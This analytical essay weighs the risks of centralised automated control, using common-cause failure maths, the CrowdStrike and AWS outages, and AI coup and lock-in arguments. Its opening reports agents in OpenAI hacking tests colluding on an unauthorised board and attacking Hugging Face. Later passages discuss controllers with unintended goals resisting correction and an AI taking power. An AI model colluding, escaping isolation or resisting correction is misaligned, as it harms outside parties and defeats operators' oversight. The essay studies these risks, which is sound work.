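The clearest case of AI agents coordinating against their operators' wishes happened outside a simulation. While OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills, some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

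For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, an Argentine university's account of the findings, reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them then joined the attack. This is collusion as Hammond and colleagues use the term, although it involved no rival companies or prices.

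Isolation matters because it keeps one agent's misconduct from spreading to the others. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 1,200 agents has a one in a thousand chance of finding a forbidden plan. If they are isolated, about one agent will find it on average. If they can communicate, there is a 70 per cent chance that at least one finds it, and it may then spread to all of them. Testing agents individually would give a failure rate of 0.1 per cent in both cases.

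The harm in July was a break-in at one company, far below a global catastrophe. To cause a catastrophe on that scale, a similar attack would have to reach systems that keep people alive, such as electricity or water, in many countries at once. The agents would also have to keep going after their operator tried to stop them. OpenAI ran the agents in July and could shut them down once it knew what they were doing, but it did not know until nine days after the attack began, a week after it had ended. The attack was slow compared with the Slammer worm, and people had ample time to respond, but they had no system for identifying in time whose agents were responsible.

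## How a single controller makes failures common

Central control can make failures rarer but the worst failure more likely. With a single registry of all AI agents, Hugging Face could probably have identified within minutes whose agents were attacking it. But every company in the registry would depend on it, so one fault could stop all their agents at once or cause every company to miss an attack.

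### The common-cause sum

Suppose ten sites, such as data centres, each have a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. Now suppose 5 per cent of each site's failures come from one cause that hits all ten, such as a faulty instruction from a shared controller. The chance that all ten fail together is then about 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000, each year.

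| Share of failures with a common cause | Average number of failed sites | Chance that at least one fails | Chance that all ten fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 9.6% | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 5 per cent | 0.1 | 9.2% | 1 in 2,000 |
| All | 0.1 | 1% | 1 in 100 |

No real system comes close to 10⁻²⁰, because sites without a common controller still share suppliers, weather and software. The useful comparison is therefore between more sharing and less. Suppose a controller halves each site's failure rate to 0.5 per cent but raises the common share from 5 to 20 per cent. The average number of failed sites falls by half, but the chance that all ten fail doubles to 1 in 1,000. There would still be a 98 per cent chance of no joint failure in twenty years, and the operators would then have two decades of evidence that the controller worked. If the common share stayed below 10 per cent, the controller would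 also make a joint failure less likely, but operators cannot tell from a short record whether it is.

Sharing a controller lowers the chance that at least one site fails, even though it raises the chance that all of them fail together. Separate controllers are therefore safer when working sites can stand in for failed ones, but a shared controller is safer when one failure is enough for disaster. For example, suppose an attacker can send the same dangerous order to ten DNA companies. Ten independent screens that each miss 1 per cent of such orders give the attacker a 9.6 per cent chance of success, while one common screen with the same miss rate gives 1 per cent.

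### Banks that diversify in the same way

Failures can have a common cause even without a single controller. Nicholas Beale and colleagues showed in 2011 how this can happen among banks when each tries to reduce its own risk. A bank that spreads its money over several kinds of asset is less likely to fail. But if every bank spreads its money in the same way, a loss that ruins one of them ruins the rest.

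A small version with invented numbers has two banks and two assets. Each asset independently has a 9 per cent chance of a bad loss and a 1 per cent chance of a terrible one. A bad loss ruins a bank only if all its money is in assets that suffer at least a bad loss, while a terrible loss ruins any bank with at least half its money in that asset. If each bank puts everything into a different asset, each fails 10 per cent of the time, and both fail 1 per cent of the time. If both split their money evenly, each fails only 2.8 per cent of the time, but whenever one fails, the other does too.

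Splitting is clearly better for each bank, but it is better for everyone else only if two failures at once do less than ten times as much harm as one. Economies can usually withstand a single bank failure but struggle to withstand many, so a regulator may have to choose between making each bank as safe as possible and making the banks different from one another.

### Algorithms that share mistakes

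*Algorithmic monoculture* is the use of the same algorithm, or of algorithms with shared parts, by many decision-makers. One worry is that they will all fail in a crisis, much as a single disease can destroy a field of identical plants. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that monoculture can also do harm in normal conditions.

Suppose two firms, choosing in random order, each hire one of three candidates, one of whom is much better than the others. Each firm's own ranking puts her first 60 per cent of the time, while a shared algorithm does so 70 per cent of the time. A ranking that does not put her first is equally likely to put her second or third. If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires her whenever it ranks her in the top two, which is 85 per cent of the time. If both use their own rankings, the first firm hires her 60 per cent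 of the time. When it does not, the second firm's separate ranking places her above the other remaining candidate 70 per cent of the time, so one of the two firms hires her 88 per cent of the time overall.

Each firm is more likely to hire the best candidate if it uses the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, so both will adopt it. Together they will hire worse, because the second firm will repeat the first firm's mistake instead of benefiting from a fresh opinion. A much better algorithm would make up for this loss, but in this example it would need to rank the best candidate first more than 76 per cent of the time.

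Buying AI monitors from several suppliers may not restore that fresh opinion, because the monitors may have been trained on the same data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why models trained on one dataset fail together. Training again on the same data can produce a model that gets the case right if the failure comes from random choices during training, but not if the data lack the relevant examples.

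If one attack in a thousand is of a particular kind, a dataset of 1,000 attacks has a 37 per cent chance of containing none of that kind, and every model trained on it may then miss such attacks. The dataset would need about 4,600 attacks to bring that chance below 1 per cent. No dataset would contain an entirely new attack.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) used existing datasets to test whether systems that share components fail the same people. Sharing training data reliably made the same people more likely to get bad results from every system. Sharing a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks) had mixed results, because the effect depended on how they adapted it.

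### Designs tuned to the expected danger

In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle describe a related weakness in systems tuned to perform well despite known hazards. Such systems withstand the disturbances their designers expected, but are extremely sensitive to design flaws and to shocks nobody planned for.

Their standard example is a forest with firebreaks. Suppose a strip of 100 trees has room for four breaks, any fire burns the whole block between two breaks, and 90 per cent of sparks land among the 20 trees at the western end. An owner who wants the smallest average loss might divide those 20 trees into blocks of five and leave the other 80 as one block. The average fire then burns 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 80 = 12.5 trees, compared with 20 if the breaks are evenly spaced. But the worst fire burns 80 trees instead of 20. If the sparks start to land evenly along the strip, the average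 loss with this layout rises to 65 trees.

*Complexity and robustness* (2002) argues that this mixture of strength and fragility is inevitable in complex systems, which may be too strong a claim. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* solves the forest model mathematically and shows that a designer can give up some average performance to avoid total ruin, as the owner with evenly spaced breaks does. The designer still has to decide how large a loss counts as ruin.

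Protective parts can also introduce faults. Alderson and Doyle argue in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures* (2010) that engineers add complexity to systems mainly to make them robust, and that this complexity can create new fragility.

### Welchia, August 2003

The word "worm" first described helpful programs. Moore and colleagues trace it to John Shoch and Jon Hupp of Xerox, who used it in 1982 for programs that moved around a local network and did maintenance. (One of them went wrong overnight and left about a hundred machines dead.)

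In August 2003, an unknown author released Welchia, a supposedly helpful worm. Another worm, Blaster, was already spreading through a flaw in Windows. Welchia got in through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, tried to download Microsoft's patch and restarted the machine, according to a statement by the security company Symantec in ITWeb. To find new machines, it sent out so many test messages that it overloaded company networks and hindered the removal of Blaster. It also installed the patch improperly, according to a copy of Microsoft's alert on PKI Solutions.

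The US Navy had kept Blaster out by updating its antivirus software, but Welchia reached its network at 3.05 p.m. on Monday 18 August. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that web services on 50,000 PCs almost stopped. Symantec released an update that could detect the worm late that evening, and the Navy's contractor, EDS, began installing it within minutes, according to a Navy statement in IT World Canada. By Wednesday morning the Navy had contained the worm.

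Accounts of the severity differ. Weaver (2003), in *Re: msblast.d and a review of defensive worms*, passed on a report that three quarters of the network was unusable, and thought this should end any interest in defensive worms. EDS denied that the network had been down and reported intermittent delays. The network had about 97,000 users, so 50,000 PCs would probably have been closer to half of it than three quarters.

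Welchia affected only the unclassified part of the network. The Marine Corps escaped because it had not finished moving to the shared network and was still running its old one.

Like Drexler's active shield, Welchia was a self-copying defence in which every unit had the same design. Nobody controlled it, and nobody could recall it when the design turned out to be bad.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

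The security company CrowdStrike makes software that runs deep inside Windows and starts early when a computer boots, so that it can catch attacks that start early too. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says that the company sent out faulty new instructions for detecting attacks at 04.09 UTC on 19 July and was able to withdraw them 78 minutes later. By then they had crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024), and disrupted airlines, banks, media and healthcare. That is over a hundred times as many machines as Slammer is known to have infected.

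CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the crash to a mismatch between two parts of its software. One was built to use 21 pieces of information about each event, but the other supplied only 20. The company's tests and four earlier sets of instructions accepted any value for the 21st, so the software never had to read it. The program that checked new instructions was also built for 21. On 19 July, a new instruction required a particular value for the 21st. The software read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

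Withdrawing the instructions protected machines that had not yet received them but did little for those that had already crashed. Many of these crashed on every restart before they could fetch the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97 per cent of its Windows sensors were back online by 24 July and about 99 per cent by 29 July, with the remaining gap within the normal weekly variation.

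Mac and Linux machines were unaffected, as were Windows machines that were switched off or running older versions of the software. Competition between security companies also limited the damage. Microsoft estimated that the update had affected less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines.

### The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

In October 2025, a fault in an automated system disrupted Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, for over fourteen hours. The system managed records in the Domain Name System (DNS), which computers use to turn names into numerical addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the fault to the Northern Virginia region's records for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on.

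A program called the Planner writes plans that list which addresses to use. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, apply the plans from separate locations, so that the work continues if one copy fails. On 19 October, one Enactor ran unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but before it finished, a second Enactor installed a much newer plan. The slow Enactor then overwrote the newer plan with its own. The second Enactor's clean-up routine deleted this old plan, and with it every address for DynamoDB's main entry point in the region. The resulting inconsistency prevented all three Enactors from making further updates, and engineers had to repair it by hand.

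| Pacific time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11.48 p.m. | DynamoDB's addresses disappear |
| 12.38 a.m. | Engineers identify the source of the problem |
| 2.25 a.m. | Engineers finish restoring the addresses |
| 4.14 a.m. | Engineers limit new work and restart the jammed programs that manage AWS's servers |
| 9.36 a.m. | Engineers switch off an automatic safeguard that is removing healthy equipment |
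| 2.20 p.m. | The main disruption ends |

The original fault lasted less than three hours. Most of the disruption after that came from attempts to recover. The programs that manage the servers had lost contact with many of them during the fault, and tried to reconnect to them all at once. The attempts took so long that they timed out and rejoined the queue. Later, new servers came into use before their network connections were ready. Automatic health checks registered this as equipment failure, and repeatedly removed and restored working capacity.

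More than 75 AWS services were affected at the worst point, according to Converge Digest, and heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025) reports that the messaging service Signal was out for hours. Servers that were already running kept running, and customers with copies of their data in other regions could still use them, although updates lagged. But for about an hour and a half, some users of a data-analysis service could not run queries in any region, because the service checked their identities in Virginia.

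Alderson and Doyle's argument fits this failure well. AWS ran three Enactors to protect the system, and the failure required two of them to interfere with each other. Running three copies of a program protects well against a broken machine, but not against a mistake in the program.

All three incidents fell far short of a global catastrophe. They mostly interrupted work, and people outside the failed systems still had electricity, transport and tools to repair those systems. A controller could do far more lasting harm if it ran the electricity supply of many countries, or if its failure destroyed equipment that takes years to replace.

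### What a central system does better

The same cases are also evidence for central control. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty instructions in little over an hour, and AWS switched off the faulty automation worldwide after the outage. Repair is much slower when thousands of separate owners have to act. Most owners, for example, took sixteen days to patch against Code Red. A central operator can also impose one standard on everybody, which helps when an attacker looks for the weakest site.

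A central system can also detect attacks too faint for operators to notice at any single site. Suppose each of 1,000 sites receives about 100 harmless probes a day, give or take 10, and a new attack adds five to each. That increase is within the normal variation at each site. But if the variation at each site is independent, the total would normally be about 100,000, give or take 320, so an extra 5,000 would be obvious. This is a strong argument for pooling data but a weaker one for central action, because operators could share data and still decide separately what to block.

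Whether these benefits outweigh the risk of joint failure depends on the harm. A company that loses money in proportion to the number of failed machines should care mainly about the average number of failures, which central control may well reduce. A society that can cope with one failed hospital network but not ten at once should spend more to keep them separate. After the AWS outage, customers debated adding backups in other regions or leaving the public cloud, according to InfoQ (2025). Either could reduce dependence on Virginia, but a small company that runs its own servers may have more failures.

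### Staged release and independent back-ups

Operators can recover some independence without giving up central control. In a *staged release*, they send a change to a small group first, watch what happens, then send it to larger groups. CrowdStrike already did this with new versions of its software, which went to its own staff, then early adopters, then everyone else. Customers could also stay one or two versions behind. The detection instructions skipped these stages because the company had designed them to respond to threats at "operational speed". CrowdStrike has since begun releasing these instructions in stages and given customers more control over when they receive them.

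If CrowdStrike had sent the update first to 1 per cent of the machines it crashed, and stopped there, it would have crashed 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. A staged release like this works well for faults that appear quickly on most machines, but badly for faults that need rare conditions. A trial on 5,000 machines has a 99 per cent chance of revealing a fault that affects one machine in a thousand, but only a 0.5 per cent chance of revealing one that affects one in a million. The flaw in AWS's system appeared only when the timing of two programs overlapped in a rare way, so a short trial would probably have missed it.

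An independent back-up can help with rare faults too. If all ten sites in the earlier example had a back-up system that failed 1 per cent of the time for unrelated reasons, the chance of losing all ten would fall from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 200,000. But if a tenth of the main system's joint failures also disabled the back-up, the chance would fall only to about 1 in 18,000. A back-up with different software and operators is therefore worth much more than a second copy of the main system, even though it costs more to maintain and its operators get less practice.

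### Whether a fast defence can wait

Waiting gives the threat time to grow. During an hour-long trial, the Code Red worm would have roughly tripled, while an epidemic that doubles every five days would have grown by less than 1 per cent. The Slammer worm would have finished spreading before the trial produced any results. In its early phase, it would have grown about 130-fold during even a one-minute trial.

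The Navy's experience with Welchia shows how caution can do harm over a longer period. Microsoft had released the repair about a month earlier, but the Navy was still testing it because earlier repairs had caused trouble. It had planned to install the repair the week Welchia struck. Captain Chris Christopher, one of the network's managers, told Route Fifty that caution "usually" rewards you but "sometimes it penalizes you", and said he wished the Navy had acted two days sooner.

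This does not excuse CrowdStrike's decision to release its instructions immediately. They were meant to collect data about possible new attack techniques, and the company's reports do not describe any outbreak that needed stopping that morning. An hour's delay would probably have done little harm. Operators could release all routine changes in stages and keep immediate release for emergencies. But they would then use the riskiest procedure when they had the least time to think, and a false alarm could trigger it.

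Operators could make the emergency procedure safer by testing the machinery slowly in advance and strictly limiting what an urgent message can make it do. These limits protect people only if they hold even when the message is wrong. The short quarantines designed by Zou and colleagues limit the harm from a mistaken block because it soon ends by itself. CrowdStrike had separated its slowly tested software from its quick instructions, but the software lacked a check that would have rejected a request for a 21st item from a list of 20.

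Against a threat as fast as Slammer, designers can use different systems at the same time instead of testing one system in stages. They could give each network one of three different filters, so that a faulty filter would disrupt only a third of the networks. But a filter that missed the worm would leave a third of the networks open, and a defence against fast worms has to cover nearly every network. Running all three filters on every network, and blocking whatever at least two of them reject, avoids that gap. If each filter misses 1 per cent of attacks and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of ordinary traffic, and their errors are independent, both error rates fall to about 3 in 10,000. If the filters learned from the same data, much of that improvement could disappear.

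## Seizure, wrong goals and permanence of central control

A controller that never crashed and never raised a false alarm could still cause a catastrophe. Someone could seize it and use it to rule, it could pursue a goal its makers did not intend, or it could protect itself so well that nobody could ever replace it. Staged releases and back-ups do little against these risks because they make the controller more reliable, which would also help a tyrant.

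### Why totalitarian states have ended

Totalitarian governments, which try to remake their subjects as well as rule them, killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. The main ones did not last very long, and Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, asks whether this was inherent or an accident. Nazi Germany had no serious internal opposition and fell only because it lost a war. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and were very secure even while their policies starved millions of people. Caplan, an economist, infers that the Soviet and Chinese regimes softened because later leaders were unwilling to keep inflicting such misery, not because the misery itself brought them down. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping in effect privatised Chinese farming, and Gorbachev lost control of his moderate reforms.

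Caplan argues that totalitarian states were vulnerable during succession because freer states existed alongside them. Senior officials could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier, and they lost faith in their own system. A regime could cut itself off, as North Korea has done, but it would then stop learning from the rest of the world and might fall so far behind that other countries could remove it at little risk. A totalitarian world government could stagnate safely because nobody would overtake it, and its future leaders would have nothing better to compare it with.

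Caplan doesn't think better surveillance would make such a government last much longer, because the Soviet Union after Stalin could keep the nation in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The real threat came from secret sceptics inside the ruling party. He therefore worries more about brain scans that would expose such people, genetic tests that would keep them out, and medicines that would let a leader live for centuries without a successor. He may underestimate surveillance, since a system that recorded every official all day, as Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon would, might expose many secret sceptics without brain scans.

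He estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more. His estimate is 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and 25 per cent if it falls to one. He says these are guesses, but they show that he attributes nearly all of the danger to political unification.

The evidence behind them is thin. Caplan admits that the collapse of the Soviet bloc was so interconnected that it counts as roughly one case. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the path to such a regime has several unlikely steps, since it would have to dominate a large part of the world and then entrench itself. This reply is good for a world of separate states but weaker once a worldwide controller exists, because whoever seized the controller might dominate much of the world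 at once. How much power they gained would depend on what the controller could do, since the Panopticon might let someone rule the world but a system that only screens DNA orders could not.

Bostrom suggested to Caplan in correspondence that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present order does. Caplan agrees that a world government would begin democratically, but fears that it would decay later, when no free country was left outside it. Much of their disagreement is about whether a single state could conquer the rest. Bostrom thinks a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might allow this, while Caplan thinks the first state to make the breakthrough could not keep it to itself for long enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also doubt that the winner of an AI race could dominate the losers completely.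 (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as capable as the most competent people at every kind of mental work.) If these doubts are correct, there is less need for a world government to prevent a conquest.

### Orders that nobody can refuse

In August 1991, hard-line Soviet officials tried to take power from Gorbachev. Their coup collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this protection. Anyone who wants to seize a state currently needs soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse, delay or warn somebody. AI systems doing the same jobs might simply obey. They might be openly loyal to the head of a government or company, or an insider might secretly build in a loyalty that these systems then pass on to others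 they help develop. A few people with sole access to the most capable AI could also use it to plan the seizure and break into their opponents' networks.

Suppose a coup needs 1,000 people, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of refusing in a way that wrecks it. The chance that nobody wrecks it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If machines replace all but ten of those people, the chance rises to about 90 per cent. The first figure overstates the protection that large numbers give, because soldiers' decisions aren't independent: they watch one another and tend to join the side they expect to win. Even so, a coup that needs fewer people has fewer chances to fail.

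Engineers could also build machines that refuse to take part in a coup. The three researchers recommend this, along with independent audits for hidden loyalties and shared access to the most capable systems. Such a machine might be more dependable than a soldier, since a plotter could not bribe it or threaten its family. But soldiers judge largely for themselves, whereas copies of one AI system would all make roughly the same judgment, and anyone who can rewrite the system's instructions changes every copy at once. The safeguard therefore depends on how well changes to those instructions are controlled.

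Automation creates a risk of coups even without central control, because a plotter could seize a single country's machine army. Central control would spread the damage further, because a plotter who seized a worldwide controller would have no outside opponents. If each state has its own systems, a plotter who seizes one still faces all the others, and people in the captured country can still see how people live elsewhere.

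The plotter might not stay in charge, however. A comment on *AI-enabled coups* at the forum LessWrong points out that people attempting such a coup would have to trust the AI to seize power for them, and could not easily use other people to keep it in check. This would make it very easy for an AI with its own goals to take power for itself.

### A controller with the wrong goals

Engineers shape a neural network's goals indirectly, by rewarding the behaviour they want during training, so the network may end up with a different goal that produces the same behaviour. For example, a controller rewarded whenever the number of reported attacks falls might learn to prevent either the attacks or the reports. Both earn the same reward until somebody looks for unreported attacks. A capable system might also resist correction, since it can usually achieve more of any goal if it keeps running and has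 more resources.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025, applies this idea to a treaty. In one of its two endings, the United States and China let their AI systems negotiate an end to their arms race. The two systems design a third, which is supposed to serve both countries, and the governments gradually replace their computer chips with new ones that can run only this third system. But both original systems already have goals that their makers did not intend, and the third pursues a compromise between those goals. Once it no longer needs people, it kills nearly all of them with biological weapons.

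This story provides no evidence about how likely such an outcome is, and each detail makes it less likely that events will unfold in exactly that way. It is useful because it shows a gap in verification that a real treaty might also have. Inspectors could confirm that every chip ran the agreed system without learning what the system would do in ten years.

One answer is to give such work only to systems with narrow abilities. A program that counts missiles and pays out deposits doesn't need to plan ahead or understand politics, so it has little scope to pursue a goal of its own. But it can't handle a violation that its designers didn't foresee, and governments that want protection against unknown inventions will be tempted to use a more general system.

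The alternative is a capable system that accepts correction. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) describes three conditions under which a system far more capable than its overseers might do so. It might genuinely value accepting correction, but that assumes engineers can already give it the right goals. Its design might make resistance impossible, but nobody has demonstrated this for a system that capable. Or it might lack the ability to resist, which would make people safer but also remove some of the ability they wanted the controller for.

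### Losing control without a seizure

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose control even if nobody seized it and every AI system did what its owner asked. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have to pay some attention to what people want. If machines did most of the work, produced most of the tax revenue and fought the wars, firms and governments would have much less reason to do so. This could happen without anyone planning it, because a firm that kept people involved in its decisions might lose business to a faster one, and a state that protected slow firms might fall behind its rivals. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise the argument, competition and coordination failures could transfer power to AI until human feedback no longer affected how society worked.

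Oil states are a partial precedent for governments that don't need their citizens economically. Many governments that live on oil revenue collect little tax from their citizens and give them little say. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one for over fifty years since. Good institutions can evidently survive when a government needs its citizens less economically, though no government has yet been able to do without citizens altogether.

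People would also keep their votes and their property, and they might notice what was happening in time to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues think this would be harder than it sounds, because by then machines would also shape the news, culture and political advice that inform people's views. Nobody has measured how strong that effect would be, so the argument remains speculative.

The danger comes from many parties adopting AI in competition with one another and would exist without any central controller, so it is an objection to automation in general. It may even be a reason for central control, since a single authority could slow a competition that no participant could leave on its own.

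### Institutions that do not wear out

Any of these failures would do more harm if it lasted. *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of values perfectly. Institutions built on AGI could then pursue those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

Human institutions drift because their members die and new members interpret the founding documents in their own way. An AI official need not die, and an institution could store many copies of it, compare them regularly and restore any that had changed. If an unforeseen question came up, the institution could consult a fresh copy of the original AI.

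A small calculation shows how well this could work. Suppose each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of damage in a year, and the institution repairs the copies once a year by following the majority. With three copies, it loses the original if two go wrong in the same year, which would happen about once in 3,400 years. With eleven copies, six would have to go wrong together, and that would happen about once in two billion years. (A fault common to all the copies could end the arrangement much sooner.)

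The institution would also have to survive its enemies. Finnveden and colleagues suppose that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set it up and have given it the means to defend itself. An institution with serious rivals has to adapt or lose to them, so permanence is mainly a danger of central control at world level. *What is lock-in?* cites Riedel's definition, under which values are locked in if an AGI singleton holds them and they do not change over time.

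Holden Karnofsky argued that advanced AI could produce societies stable for billions of years, but later listed this among the weakest points of his case, calling his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*. The report by Finnveden and colleagues supplied much of the engineering argument he lacked. It does not show that lock-in is likely, because someone would still have to want permanence, win enough support for it and specify the values correctly. People who expect to change their minds might prefer an institution that could change too.

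Permanence can also be good, as a permanent end to slavery would be. And if Bostrom is right that people can't uninvent a dangerous technology, protection against easy nukes would have to last as long as people knew how to make them. Supporters of central control therefore need it to be durable, which is the property its critics object to. A compromise would be to make a ban hard to change but its enforcer easy to replace, though anyone able to replace the enforcer may also be able to end the ban.

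### Checks on power that fail together

Constitutions usually limit dangerous power by having several institutions check it. If a central bank explains its decisions badly, legislators can still question its governor, and the government can appoint someone else. Rost argues that these checks would stop being independent if the authority were a superintelligent machine. Publishing its reasoning, making it answer questions and imposing penalties all depend on overseers who can judge its performance. Overseers who can't do that won't understand the reasoning, know whether an answer is true, or have a good way to decide when a penalty is due. Adding more checks that need the same ability would not help much.

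The machine that Rost imagines is a fairly favourable case. It has a limited remit, people can override it, its authority expires unless they renew it, and it at least works toward its assigned task. Rome did something similar in emergencies by appointing a dictator for at most six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost attributes the arrangement's success to the dictator's limited advantage over other Romans, who could watch him, judge him and punish him if he stayed on.

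Part of Rost's conclusion is true by definition. The paper calls a gap in ability "radical" when overseers can no longer evaluate the machine well enough for the usual checks to work, so those checks necessarily fail when the gap is radical. It is unclear whether a real controller would ever be that far ahead of its overseers in the matters they had to judge. They might be able to judge its results without understanding how it works, just as passengers who don't understand aircraft engines can tell when a plane has crashed. Rost also considers only one machine, and allows that several machines with different goals might check one another.

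Judging a controller by its results is much less useful when catastrophes are rare. Suppose the world faces a 0.2 per cent chance of catastrophe each year without a controller, and a controller would reduce it to 0.02 per cent. The chance of twenty years without a catastrophe is 96 per cent without the controller and 99.6 per cent with it. Voters would therefore learn almost nothing from twenty such years about whether the controller worked, and would have to rely on explanations they might not be able to follow.

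### Bostrom's case for a singleton

Although a singleton could become a permanent tyranny, Bostrom thinks it might also stop arms races, prevent wars between states and keep competitors from wasting resources in a rush to claim them. A singleton need not be automated, so these possible benefits support centralised automated control only if no other form of unity could provide them.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the payoffs of a race to AGI as its supporters see them. If neither of two states races, each gets 3 points, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a singleton could raise each state's payoff from 2 to 3 by forbidding the race.

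They reject these payoffs because they think a hasty race would raise the risk of nuclear instability and of losing control of AI, even for the winner. Suppose a lone racer gets only 2 points. A state would then do better by holding back whenever it was more than two thirds sure that the other would too. It would need reassurance, which is much easier to provide than a world authority. The strength of the arms-race argument for a singleton therefore depends partly on whether governments understand the dangers of winning.

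Bostrom also makes an argument that better information would not answer. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he worries that unrestrained competition could gradually remove what people value. Music, play and perhaps even consciousness take up resources. If beings that do without them can copy themselves faster, they will eventually outnumber the rest, though nobody wants that result. Bostrom thinks only a singleton could reliably control this kind of evolution.

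The speed of the process depends on how fast the beings multiply. Suppose most of them spend 2 per cent of their resources on things they enjoy, while one in a million spends everything on growth. If spending everything on growth increases a population by 5 per cent a year, the growth-only beings would take nearly 14,000 years to catch up with the rest. If it doubles a population every month, as it might for digital beings, catching up would take 83 years.

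A patient population could defend itself by putting all its resources into growth for a while and enjoying the results later. That would work only if the competition eventually ended or the population became strong enough to ignore it. Otherwise, it would have to put off the enjoyment forever.

Caplan puts more weight on the benefits of competition between governments, some of which Bostrom also recognises. He argues that governments treat their citizens better when people and capital can move to a rival. This has often been true, but it depends on governments needing people. If AI ended that need, as Kulveit and colleagues argue it could, a state would lose little when its citizens left, and competition would protect them less.

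*Our society lacks good self-preservation mechanisms* lists both a stable totalitarian world regime and the erosion of core values by evolution as existential risks. A singleton might prevent that erosion but become the totalitarian regime. The erosion would probably happen more slowly, since evolution would take at least decades even in the fast example above, whereas someone could seize control of a singleton soon after it was built. This is a reason not to build one now merely to prevent a slow loss of values.

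### How safe a central controller would have to be

Whether a central controller removes more risk than it adds depends partly on how long it operates. Let *r* be the yearly risk of catastrophe without central control, *c* the yearly risk with it, and *T* the number of years. Suppose also that the controller brings a one-off risk *p* of causing a catastrophe itself, through seizure or wrong goals. The world has a better chance of avoiding catastrophe with the controller if *p* is below

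1 − ((1 − *r*)/(1 − *c*))^*T*

If the yearly risk of catastrophe is 0.2 per cent, the chance of getting through a century without one is 0.998¹⁰⁰, or 81.9 per cent. If central control cuts the yearly risk to 0.02 per cent, the chance rises to 98.0 per cent, provided that the controller does not fail. If the controller has a chance *p* of failing catastrophically during the century, the overall chance is (1 − *p*) × 98.0 per cent, so the controller is worth having only if *p* is below about 16.5 per cent.

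All of these inputs are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. Changing them makes a great difference.

| Yearly risk without control | Yearly risk with control | Chance of a safe century without control | The same with control, if it does not fail | Highest acceptable one-off risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.001% | 99.0% | 99.9% | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | 0.005% | 95.1% | 99.5% | 4.4% |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 81.9% | 90.5% | 9.5% |
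| 0.2% | 0.02% | 81.9% | 98.0% | 16.5% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 36.6% | 90.5% | 59.5% |

Two people could agree on how dangerous a controller was and still disagree about whether to build it, because they differed on how much risk the world faced without it. Someone who thinks the world faces a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe every year could reasonably accept a controller that was more likely than not to cause one. If they thought the annual risk was a hundred times lower, they should reject a controller with even a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe.

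Caplan's 25 per cent for a world with one government is above the 16.5 per cent limit, but this does not settle the question against central control, because his estimate covers a thousand years and the limit covers a century. If the yearly risks stayed the same for a thousand years, the chance of avoiding catastrophe without control would be under 14 per cent, so the limit would rise to 83.5 per cent. His estimate also leaves out the risk of a machine with the wrong goals, and he was not thinking specifically of an automated government. The comparison mainly shows how much the answer depends on the period chosen, and it is doubtful that anyone could estimate a yearly risk for the next thousand years.

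### What the calculation leaves out

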